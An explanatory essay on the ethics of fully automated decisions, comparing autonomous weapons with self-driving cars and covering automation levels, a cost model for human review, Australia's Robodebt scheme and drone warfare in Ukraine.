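# Fully automated decisions and the ethics of removing humans, from drone weapons to self-driving cars

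## What is a fully automated decision?

A fully automated decision is a decision about a particular case that takes effect before any person has reviewed that case. Examples include bank software blocking a card payment because it looks fraudulent, a naval gun firing at an incoming missile with no sailor pulling a trigger, and a driverless taxi braking for a cyclist. Most automated decisions are small and easy to undo. The most disputed ones can kill, and they are made by autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A self-driving car's software does all the driving in set conditions, and nobody in the car has to take over.

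An autonomous weapon and a self-driving car can each cause a death that no person chose at the time, yet people tend to fear the weapon and look forward to the car. The philosopher Aron Dombrovszki, in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), calls this an unjustified double standard and says that almost every argument against the weapons also counts against the cars. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what each machine has taken over from people.

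### The steps of a decision

A decision that looks like one act usually has several steps. The best-known way of dividing them comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each step has its own level of automation, from 1, where a person does all of it, to 10, where the machine does. Engineers can therefore automate one step completely and leave the next to a person.

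The device that warns pilots when their aircraft is flying into the ground measures the terrain, calculates the danger and plays a recorded voice saying "pull up!" Parasuraman and colleagues put it at level 4 for selecting an action, because it suggests one course and the pilot still has to move the controls. *REsCUE*, a tool for executive coaches that appears in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), is automated less evenly. It gathers and analyses cues from the client's behaviour entirely by itself (level 10), but leaves the coach to interpret them and decide whether to ask another question (level 1).

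Designers can split up an attack in the same way. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which twelve professional pilots worked under three arrangements. In the first, they identified the target, selected a weapon and released it themselves. In the second, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the release. In the third, the computer did everything, including the release. The pilots also had a separate tracking task, always done by hand, and they made significantly more tracking errors when they did the targeting manually than under either form of automation. So handing over steps freed attention for other work, which is one reason designers do it, though tracking error doesn't measure whether the right target was hit. Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes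 what people do as well as replacing some of it. A pilot who only releases the weapon now has to vouch for an identification that somebody or something else made.

The military version of the four steps is the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, developed by the American colonel John Boyd. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop to show where decision support systems fit. These systems sift intelligence and can also rank possible courses of action, so they do most of the observing and orienting and much of the deciding. If a commander then picks the top-ranked option, the decision is not fully automated, because the commander has still reviewed the case, however little they added.

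### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes where the person stands in relation to these steps.

| Human's place | What the person does | Weapon | Civilian system |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve or perform each action | A bomb that a pilot releases from an aircraft | The "pull up" warning |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the machine | An anti-missile gun whose operator can halt its fire | Cruise control |
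| Out of the loop | Has no part once the system is running | A landmine | Software that blocks a card payment |

The boundary between "on" and "out" is less firm than the table suggests. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. Dombrovszki lists it as an on-the-loop weapon because a supervisor holds a veto. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classes it as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react falls far behind the machine's. The two sources differ only on how much a veto matters when there is hardly any time to use it. The entry treats the difference between "on" and "out" as one of degree, which seems right. A commander can switch off a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in its sector, but the switch gives little protection to someone who has just walked in.

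The distinction between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop is much sharper. A system with a human in the loop acts only after someone agrees, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless someone objects in time, so it can act on a case nobody has reviewed. Decisions made with a human on the loop are already fully automated, even though a person can stop them.

### Driving levels and autonomous weapons

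The standard vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation according to who drives from moment to moment and who responds when the software fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who copes with failure |
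|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, while software handles either steering or speed | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Software handles steering and speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Software, in set conditions | A person who must respond when prompted |
| 4 | High driving automation | Software, in set conditions | Software |
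| 5 | Full driving automation | Software, wherever a typical driver could manage | Software |

"Self-driving car" usually means a car operating at Level 4 or 5 on SAE International's scale. The important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take the wheel within seconds. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop, and a person may have to drive only to go beyond the area where the system works. Manufacturers assign the levels according to what they designed the feature to do, not according to a test. SAE's scheme therefore still counts a person who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car as the one who is ready to take over. Similarly, describing a human as "on the loop" does not show that the person is able to intervene.

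No comparable scale is in general use for weapons. Instead there is a single threshold, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, draws at weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors trigger the strike when something matches a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The technology can be crude, and even mines qualify. Weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked do not qualify, and neither does software that only advises.

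The two schemes classify similar machines differently. A drone that flies itself for six hours and then waits for an operator to choose a target is not an autonomous weapon, although it does in the air roughly what a Level 4 car does on the road. An automatic emergency brake senses an obstacle and acts without anyone's approval, much as an anti-missile gun does, but SAE International leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver is still driving. A car whose only automation is an emergency brake is at Level 0. A mine may also act only once, after years of doing nothing, but that single act is enough to classify it as an autonomous weapon.

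SAE International and the ICRC also treat human supervision differently. At Level 2, a person supervises the software, so SAE calls that person the driver. The ICRC considers a gun that picks its own targets an autonomous weapon even when an operator watches it in real time, as operators do with almost all such weapons today.

The largest mismatch is in what people have decided before the machine starts. SAE International's definition of the driving task excludes choosing whether, when and where to travel. A passenger names an address, and the software has to get there without hitting anyone. A taxi fleet's software may also choose destinations, but for purposes the fleet's operator has defined. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon names a type of target, and perhaps an area and a period, but not which object the weapon will hit or when, even though hitting a target is the weapon's task.

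SAE International uses "full" to describe how widely a car can drive. It reserves the word for Level 5 and considers it a mistake to call a Level 4 taxi "fully automated" if it works only in one city centre. But that taxi still makes a fully automated decision each time it brakes or changes lane without anyone's review, and so does a Level 3 car in a traffic jam.

### Choosing in advance and choosing in the moment

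People still make choices in a fully automated decision, but they make them earlier and for many cases at once. Before a self-driving car meets a cyclist, its manufacturer has decided on which roads and in what weather it may drive, engineers have set how it responds to objects in its path, regulators have permitted it, and somebody has sent it out. Before an autonomous weapon strikes, designers have written the target profile and a commander has chosen the place and the hours. The ICRC rejects describing weapons as "deciding" because a human always makes the decision to launch.

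Choosing in advance differs from choosing in the moment, however, because it means judging cases that nobody can yet see. In the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. A weapon might be given the profile of the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, but families fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape. A soldier looking at one truck might notice the bedding on the roof, whereas the commander who activated the weapon an hour earlier had only the profile to go by. The ICRC recommends limiting targets, area and duration until a person can judge the possible cases beforehand, which is far easier for an enemy submarine with a distinctive sonar signature than for a truck.

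Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the time of use, and that autonomous systems may therefore have to run at human speed. This is persuasive for the truck but less so for a car's brakes, because an engineer has months to work on a rule and can test it in many situations, while a driver has perhaps a second to decide. Decisions made in advance seem to be an adequate substitute to the extent that the situations that arise resemble the ones people had in mind.

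### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without human intervention, based on its interaction with its environment. An earlier paper by the ICRC (2019) uses the word this way for both civilian robots and weapons, and the definition also covers mines. Moral philosophers in the tradition that goes back to Kant use a far more demanding definition, in which an autonomous being governs itself. It can reflect on its aims, accept or reject the principles it acts on, and answer for the result. A mine can't do any of this, and it is doubtful that any machine can.

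SAE International stopped using the word "autonomous" partly because it can mean self-governing. In SAE's view, even the most advanced driving system runs algorithms and follows its users' commands, so it does not govern itself. SAE also objected on technical grounds that a car that relies on outside sources for important data is not self-sufficient.

The ambiguity matters most when something goes wrong. *Warfare* imagines a machine with something like moral agency that can debate the merits of its own actions, and asks why anyone but the machine should then be responsible for what it did. The entry adds that no such machine exists. The ability to argue is a weak test of moral agency, since chatbots now argue about ethics when asked. If a weapon is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, responsibility for its acts traces back to the people who built and launched it. Similarly, an automated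 "decision" is a selection among possible outcomes that then takes effect, and the word does not imply that the machine understands.

### Rules of war, outside costs and dilemmas

Distinction, one of two rules from the law of war that recur in discussions of autonomous weapons, requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objects. A tank is a military object by nature and remains one, but a hotel may be one only while troops are staying in it. The rule also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, so a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC warns that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it.

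The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule allows some civilian harm, but the attacker must make this comparison before attacking. Destroying a radar might be lawful at night, when the road beside it is empty, but unlawful at noon, when the road is a crowded market. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon may not know at which of those times it will strike.

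Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision and that the decision-maker does not bear. If a delivery company's software sends its vans down a quiet street to save four minutes a trip, the residents bear the noise and danger. Externalities can also be good. For example, a car that brakes early also protects pedestrians who didn't pay for it.

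An ethical dilemma is a choice in which every option wrongs or harms someone, or breaks a duty. A car's passengers and designers face one when the car cannot stop in time and can only hit the person ahead or swerve into a cyclist. A decision can be difficult without being a dilemma, as when a blurred shape on a camera is very hard to classify but the right response is obvious once someone knows what the shape is.

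Fully automated decisions raise three main questions. Which decisions should people hand over entirely to machines? How should the answer change when the harm falls on bystanders, or when every option harms someone? And is there a good reason to judge a weapon more harshly than a car when either kills without a person deciding, or is Dombrovszki right that there is none?

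## Which features of a decision speak for or against full automation?

Few people object to software that filters junk email, but most would reject software that sent people to prison without a judge. Blocking a suspicious card payment, shooting down a missile and calculating a welfare payment fall in between. These decisions differ in several ways that matter for automation, and some features of a decision often favour automation while others count against it.

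### Error rates and speed

A machine's error rate matters only in comparison with that of the people who would otherwise decide. A proper comparison requires knowing how often each misses a real problem, how often each raises a false alarm, and how serious each kind of mistake is, as *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out. Engineers tune spam filters to let some spam through because an unwanted advertisement wastes only a second or two, while a hidden job offer can do real damage.

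In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems, ranks decisions by "predictability", meaning how much better than chance the best available system performs. A coin toss is at the bottom of his scale, spam and card fraud are in between, and driving is near the top because the physics is well understood. Low predictability alone is not a reason to prefer people. Dhar puts long-term investing close to the coin toss, and people typically do no better than chance at it either.

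Speed is the main argument for automatic missile defence. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 9 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds to notice it, rule out a friendly aircraft, agree to fire and hit it. Waiting for approval may have the same effect as deciding not to shoot. A bank also has to decide quickly whether to approve a card payment, because the customer is waiting at the till.

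Speed favours automation only where delay does harm, and it also lets errors pile up before anyone notices. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, lists many wrong decisions in a short period as a risk in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), the philosopher Patrick Lin gives a harmless example in which two pricing programs on Amazon, which anyone glancing at the price would have stopped, reacted to each other until a textbook cost millions of dollars.

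### The cost of an error, and whether anyone can undo it

The more harm an error can do, the more predictable a decision must be before Dhar would hand it to a machine. Online advertising easily meets this standard because a badly chosen advertisement does almost no harm. Predicting who will develop diabetes did not meet it in 2016, because the best systems still missed too many cases and a missed case could lead to the loss of a limb.

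Errors that do equal harm at first can differ greatly in how easily people can correct them. A bank can unblock a card after a phone call, and a message wrongly sent to the junk folder can still be read the next day. But nobody can undo an interceptor's strike on an airliner, and a court that quashes a prison sentence cannot return the months already served. If errors are easy to correct, an organisation can let the machine act and repair the mistakes that come to light, but if they are impossible to correct, any human check has to come before the machine acts.

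The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four impact levels for federal agencies' decisions, from those whose effects are usually reversible and brief (Level I) to those whose effects are often irreversible and perpetual (Level IV). Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

How agencies calculate the level weakens the rule somewhat. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up points from 65 risk questions, and those on impact, including reversibility, supply at most 52 of the 169 possible points. A system with all 52 and no others would score 31% and fall in Level II, where it could run without a person. A real system is unlikely to score zero on everything else, but adding the points allows a low-risk data set to offset an irreversible result.

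### Right answers, familiar cases and value judgements

Errors in spam filtering and card fraud detection often come to light, which is a great advantage for automation. Users move good messages out of the junk folder and cardholders report payments they never made, so engineers can count errors and correct the software. But this evidence is uneven, because a bank usually hears about the fraud it let through, while an honest customer whose payment failed may just use another card without reporting the problem.

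No later event shows that a criminal sentence should have been three years rather than four. Even the factual part of sentencing, predicting whether someone will offend again, is hard to check, because a person in prison has little chance to prove the prediction wrong.

A good record is also a poor guide to cases unlike the earlier ones. Dhar considers these "edge cases" perhaps the biggest obstacle to using machines that learn from data, because people can apply common sense to a bizarre situation and nobody knows exactly what the machine has learned. Lin's example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a robot can misread as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. A bank's software may have similar trouble distinguishing a customer on a first trip abroad from a thief.

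Spam filtering and missile defence both face opponents who deliberately change their methods to get past them. But a spam filter processes so many messages each day that its engineers soon see what has changed, and a missed message does little harm. A ship's crew may never see a real attack before the one they have to stop, and Lin points out, in discussing robotic armies, that an adversary is unlikely to make its machines available for testing.

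Some decisions require value judgements as well as facts. A judge passing sentence weighs punishment, deterrence, mercy and the safety of others, and two well-informed judges may disagree without either having made a mistake. More accurate predictions would not settle how much weight mercy deserves. Predictions may also carry over old injustices. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, told a National Academy of Engineering forum that the risk factors used for bail, sentencing and parole were biased against dark-skinned people. Some critics object in principle to a machine passing judgement on a person, however accurate it is.

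Administrative law makes a similar distinction. OPC separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence or has made "reasonable efforts". Parliamentary committees in Australia check whether a bill would let software make decisions that need judgement, because fixed criteria can prevent officials from considering each case on its merits. A welfare rate set by a formula in an Act also reflects value judgements, but legislators made them openly when they passed the formula, so the software only has to calculate.

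### Appeal

With an appeals process, a human checks a decision only after it is made, and only if somebody complains. This saves a lot of work, since officials look at just 2% of cases if 2% of people appeal. But the saving is worthwhile only if the people who complain are mostly the people wronged by the automated decisions.

Whether people can get a wrong decision corrected depends on whether they know about it, understand it, have the time and evidence to dispute it, and can reach someone with the power to change it. The target of a weapon has no chance to appeal, and the sender of an email that ended up in a junk folder usually doesn't know. A person whose welfare payment has stopped knows, but may lack the documents or the confidence to challenge a government department, and still has to pay rent while waiting for the answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better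 Practice Guide* (2025) therefore asks Australian agencies to find and fix their systems' errors themselves, as well as provide avenues of review.

### When does human review pay?

A simple model puts several of these considerations together. Imagine an insurance office whose software approves or refuses small claims. The manager wants to know whether a clerk should look at each decision before it takes effect. Six quantities matter:

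- e is the machine's error rate.
- c is the share of the machine's errors that the clerk catches.
- L is the loss from an uncaught error.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the clerk wrongly overrides.
- M is the loss from each wrong override.
- R is the cost of reviewing one case, including the cost of delay.

Without a clerk, the expected loss per case is e × L. A clerk who catches a share c of the errors reduces this by e × c × L. But the clerk also spoils some of the decisions that the software got right, at an expected cost of (1 − e) × f × M, and the review itself costs R. So review pays when

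e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × M + R.

Suppose the clerk catches half the errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one correct decision in twenty (f = 0.05), at a loss of $100 each time (M = 100).

| Error rate (e) | Loss per uncaught error (L) | Review and delay (R) | Gain from review | Total cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $3 | $10 | $7.90 | Yes |
| 1% | $1,000 | $3 | $5 | $7.95 | No |
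| 1% | $10,000 | $3 | $50 | $7.95 | Yes |
| 1% | $10,000 | Over $50 | $50 | Over $54.95 | No |

Review begins to pay once the software is wrong in about 1.6% of cases if an error costs $1,000, or about 0.16% if it costs $10,000. When the software errs in 1% of cases and an error costs $1,000, even a free review would barely be worth having, since it would gain $5 but lose $4.95 through the clerk's own mistakes. In the last row, delay outweighs a large benefit, as it does for a ship's crew with 30 seconds to act. The tipping point is an R of $45.05.

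*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Reviewing a field is worthwhile if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, k is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. If r is 1% and a review costs $3, the cut-off is 98.7% for an error that costs $1,000 and 96% for one that costs $100. An office that used one cut-off for every field would review some too often and others too rarely.

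A reviewer can also check only part of the work. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told an AI reviewer that looking up one line took 3 minutes and that a missed error would waste 10 hours. A complete check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. But a single lookup caught about a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

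Many systems attach a probability to each case, so people can review only the doubtful ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds. The software accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects cases below the lower one, and people review as many of the cases in between as they have time for. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) sends people the cases where review is expected to save the most, and stops when further review would save nothing. A bank could use either method to approve ordinary payments automatically and phone customers about a few unusual ones.

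Both methods rely on the software's probabilities being roughly right. If the software assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the case never reaches a person. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-benefit payments, suggests how much this can matter. When people checked only the cases that the software had flagged, and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions met the target. The number rose to 24 when people corrected only 60% of the flagged errors but also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors real reviewers catch, and the results are often discouraging.

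### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It is one of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making, mainly because it was investigated by a royal commission, a public inquiry that can demand evidence. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) draws on 115 witnesses and more than 10,000 exhibits.

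Before Robodebt, officials already compared the income people declared to the Department of Human Services with the income employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers manually reviewed only about 20,000 of the most promising discrepancies a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal staff time. It was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

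Under the new scheme, the department sent people a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the income reported by the employer evenly across the fortnights of the period it covered, often a whole year. If the fortnightly average was above what the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty.

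The law, however, based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefit for the other half. The software would average the A$20,800 total over the year, treat the student as having earned A$800 in every fortnight on benefit, and issue a demand for repayment, even though the student had declared everything correctly.

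Officials had plenty of warning. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department still went ahead in September 2016, and soon expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, starting as many cases in a week as officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

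The government stopped raising debts solely on this basis in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme was meant to save money, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts its cost to the government at about A$565 million. The royal commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and has links to several suicides.

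Robodebt's decisions had a right answer, but the scheme went wrong on nearly every other consideration. A person's earnings in a given fortnight are a matter of fact, and payslips or an employer could usually establish them. The department had the legal power to ask employers but chose to make recipients find the evidence, for periods up to five years back, even though its website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

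Speed was no excuse either. Nobody needed a decision within the week about money that the department had paid out years earlier.

Averaging was also unsuited to many of the cases. It gives the right result for someone with a steady wage all year, but many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, as Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The scheme also pursued the files that officers had previously left alone as if they were just as promising as the ones officers had picked. Officers had picked the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and the commission thought those had probably already yielded most of the money.

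People could appeal, but appeals did little to stop the errors. Letters went to old addresses, the designers left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would reply online, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Some people still took their cases to a tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal that corrects one case but leaves a faulty rule in use is a weak safeguard when the rule applies to hundreds of thousands of people.

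The harm was only partly reversible, because the government could refund the money but not undo the distress of people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The scheme also involved at least one judgement that could not be made by arithmetic. A penalty required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, but the department assumed this from the averaged figure.

Simply putting a person in the loop would not have been enough to fix the scheme. In the 2015 pilots, staff handled cases manually but used the same tax data to raise a debt when somebody did not reply. A clerk told to approve averaged debts would have approved wrong ones. The earlier officers had been useful because they investigated and could consult the file, the recipient and the employer.

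Australia has since tightened its rules, but problems remain. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. In August 2025, however, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another automated welfare system, which had cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances. The IOI's *Automation* (2025) notes that the system had not changed when the law did. Terry Carney, a law professor whose criticism of averaging had influenced a tribunal ruling, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

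### What the model leaves out

Under the review model, checking Robodebt's decisions would have been worthwhile, provided that someone entered the right losses. Suppose that only a fifth of the averaged debts were wrong, that officers would have caught half of those, and that each wrong debt did A$2,000 of harm. Review would then have prevented an average of A$200 of harm per case, enough to pay for several hours of an officer's time. But most of that harm fell on the recipients, and in the department's accounts, a wrong debt that somebody paid looked like money recovered. L can include losses to outsiders, but a decision-maker can use the formula without counting them.

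Rights are harder to fit into the model. A person legally entitled to a benefit does not lose that entitlement because checking it would cost more than the benefit is worth. Yet under the model, a high enough R justifies leaving the error uncorrected, whoever bears it. Adding a large sum to L for every violated right would change the result, but a big enough saving could still outweigh the right.

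The model also treats errors as independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that a practical version may need to allow for correlated errors. Robodebt was an extreme case, in which one bad rule produced thousands of wrong debts. A reviewer who finds the same fault in ten files can then have the whole scheme stopped, which is worth far more than the ten corrections the formula would count.

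Finally, there is no term for accountability. When an Australian law authorises automated decisions, OPC expects it to name, by position or title, someone ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The law then typically treats the software's decision as that person's own. The public can hold that person to account, but he or she may not have seen the case or be able to explain it. After Robodebt, a public service commission inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service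 corruption*, had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, more than a year before the automated letters went out in bulk.

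## What do weapons and cars already decide without a person?

Some weapons have fired without a person approving each shot since about 1980, when the US Navy began fitting the Phalanx gun to its ships. Driverless taxis are much newer, but they already make fully automated decisions all day on public streets. How much people decide in advance varies a good deal between machines.

### Defensive guns and loitering munitions

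The crew decide when to switch the Phalanx to automatic mode, and it then handles every step from search to firing. Its radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer works out from their speed and course which ones threaten the ship. The gun then aims and fires until the radar shows that the threat has gone.

None of this requires modern AI, and the Phalanx gun does not recognise what it is shooting at. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, metal strips that ships release to confuse radar. Some rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the chaff.

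Armies have similar defences on land. Israel's Trophy system, fitted to tanks, detects an incoming rocket and destroys it just before it hits, too quickly for anyone in the tank to approve the shot. Both systems target munitions rather than people, although they can still hurt someone standing nearby.

The Israeli Harpy is an offensive loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Harpy detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list of air-defence radars and dives on a match. People choose only the area and the list, so the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon even though it dates from the last century. It cannot detect who is standing beside the radar. The Harop, a later weapon from the same manufacturer, has a camera and an operator who can pick the target, so it can leave more to a person than the Harpy does.

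### Drones that finish an attack a person started

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones does much less than the Harpy. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units already use. A pilot flew the drone with a control stick and used its video to select a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the onboard computer takes over for up to the last 500 metres.

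The pilot gathers the information and selects the target, and the drone carries out the attack. By the ICRC's definition, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. Its computer can recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but it uses this ability to follow a target the pilot has already chosen. Still, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and someone else may walk up to a targeted car in that time.

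The last stretch of a drone's flight is automated because of jamming. Close to the ground and the enemy, a drone often loses its radio link, and the pilot can't steer without video. Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld* explains that the computer locks onto the pixels the pilot has marked and keeps flying towards them even if both the radio and satellite navigation fail. But without the link, the pilot can't call off the attack either.

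The most widely repeated figures on how much autonomous navigation helps are in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Breaking Defense (2025) covered the report when it came out in March 2025. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so Ukrainian forces can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

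These numbers are reasonably consistent. An attacker needs an average of five to ten drones for each success at a 10–20% success rate, and fewer than one and a half at 70–80%. But CSIS also describes success as three to four times more likely, which matches only the smaller improvements implied by its own ranges. Going from 20% to 70% multiplies the success rate by three and a half, while going from 15% to 75% multiplies it by five.

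The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial that sent both kinds of drone against the same targets. Manufacturers have an interest in a high number. "Success" is also defined fairly loosely, because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to arrive only within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Most importantly, the rate measures whether a drone reaches what its pilot chose, so a drone that hit a car full of civilians the pilot had mistaken for soldiers would count as a success.

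Automation also lets soldiers with little training pilot drones. CSIS found that they can learn to use these drones in between 30 minutes and a day, while manual flying took extensive practice. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The equipment has since become cheap. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that one navigation module costs $50 to $100 and is in mass production.

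Russia uses the same approach on an even simpler aircraft. The Molniya is a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, and its basic version initially cost about $300. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that an operator usually marks a target, and the software then follows whatever stands out and moves against the background. The software does not classify the object, so it can't tell a tank from a tractor. All the mass-produced versions have this guidance, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

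Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much a drone did by itself, even with video of the hit. The Russian company ZALA Aero has credited its Lancet, a loitering munition, with hitting a fast-moving Ukrainian sea drone. Reports of AI upgrades suggested that software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in the video looked more like a person steering, but a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack.

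Ukraine divides the work similarly when defending against drones. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that Ukraine's newer interceptors can chase and hit an attack drone by themselves, but only after an operator has selected the target and given the command. Attack drones take minutes rather than seconds to arrive, so the operator has more time to approve the interception than a ship's crew has against a missile.

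### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets had tried to run as the drone came towards her, and she died after reaching hospital. UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) reported that Russian forces had attacked other filling stations in the city that morning, hurting at least three people.

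Seven weeks after the evening attack, which at first looked like many others, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that the drone chose its final target itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) details their reasoning. Operators had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular filling station. As it approached, its software was supposed to look for an object it had learned to recognise, probably a propane tank, and steer into it.

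The investigators had four main pieces of physical evidence:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- They contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted, and it held images of the terrain, which a drone can compare with its camera's view to find its way.
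- The memory also held code which, according to the Ukrainian experts, specified the kinds of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

Air defence officials added that the drone had been flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting radio signals.

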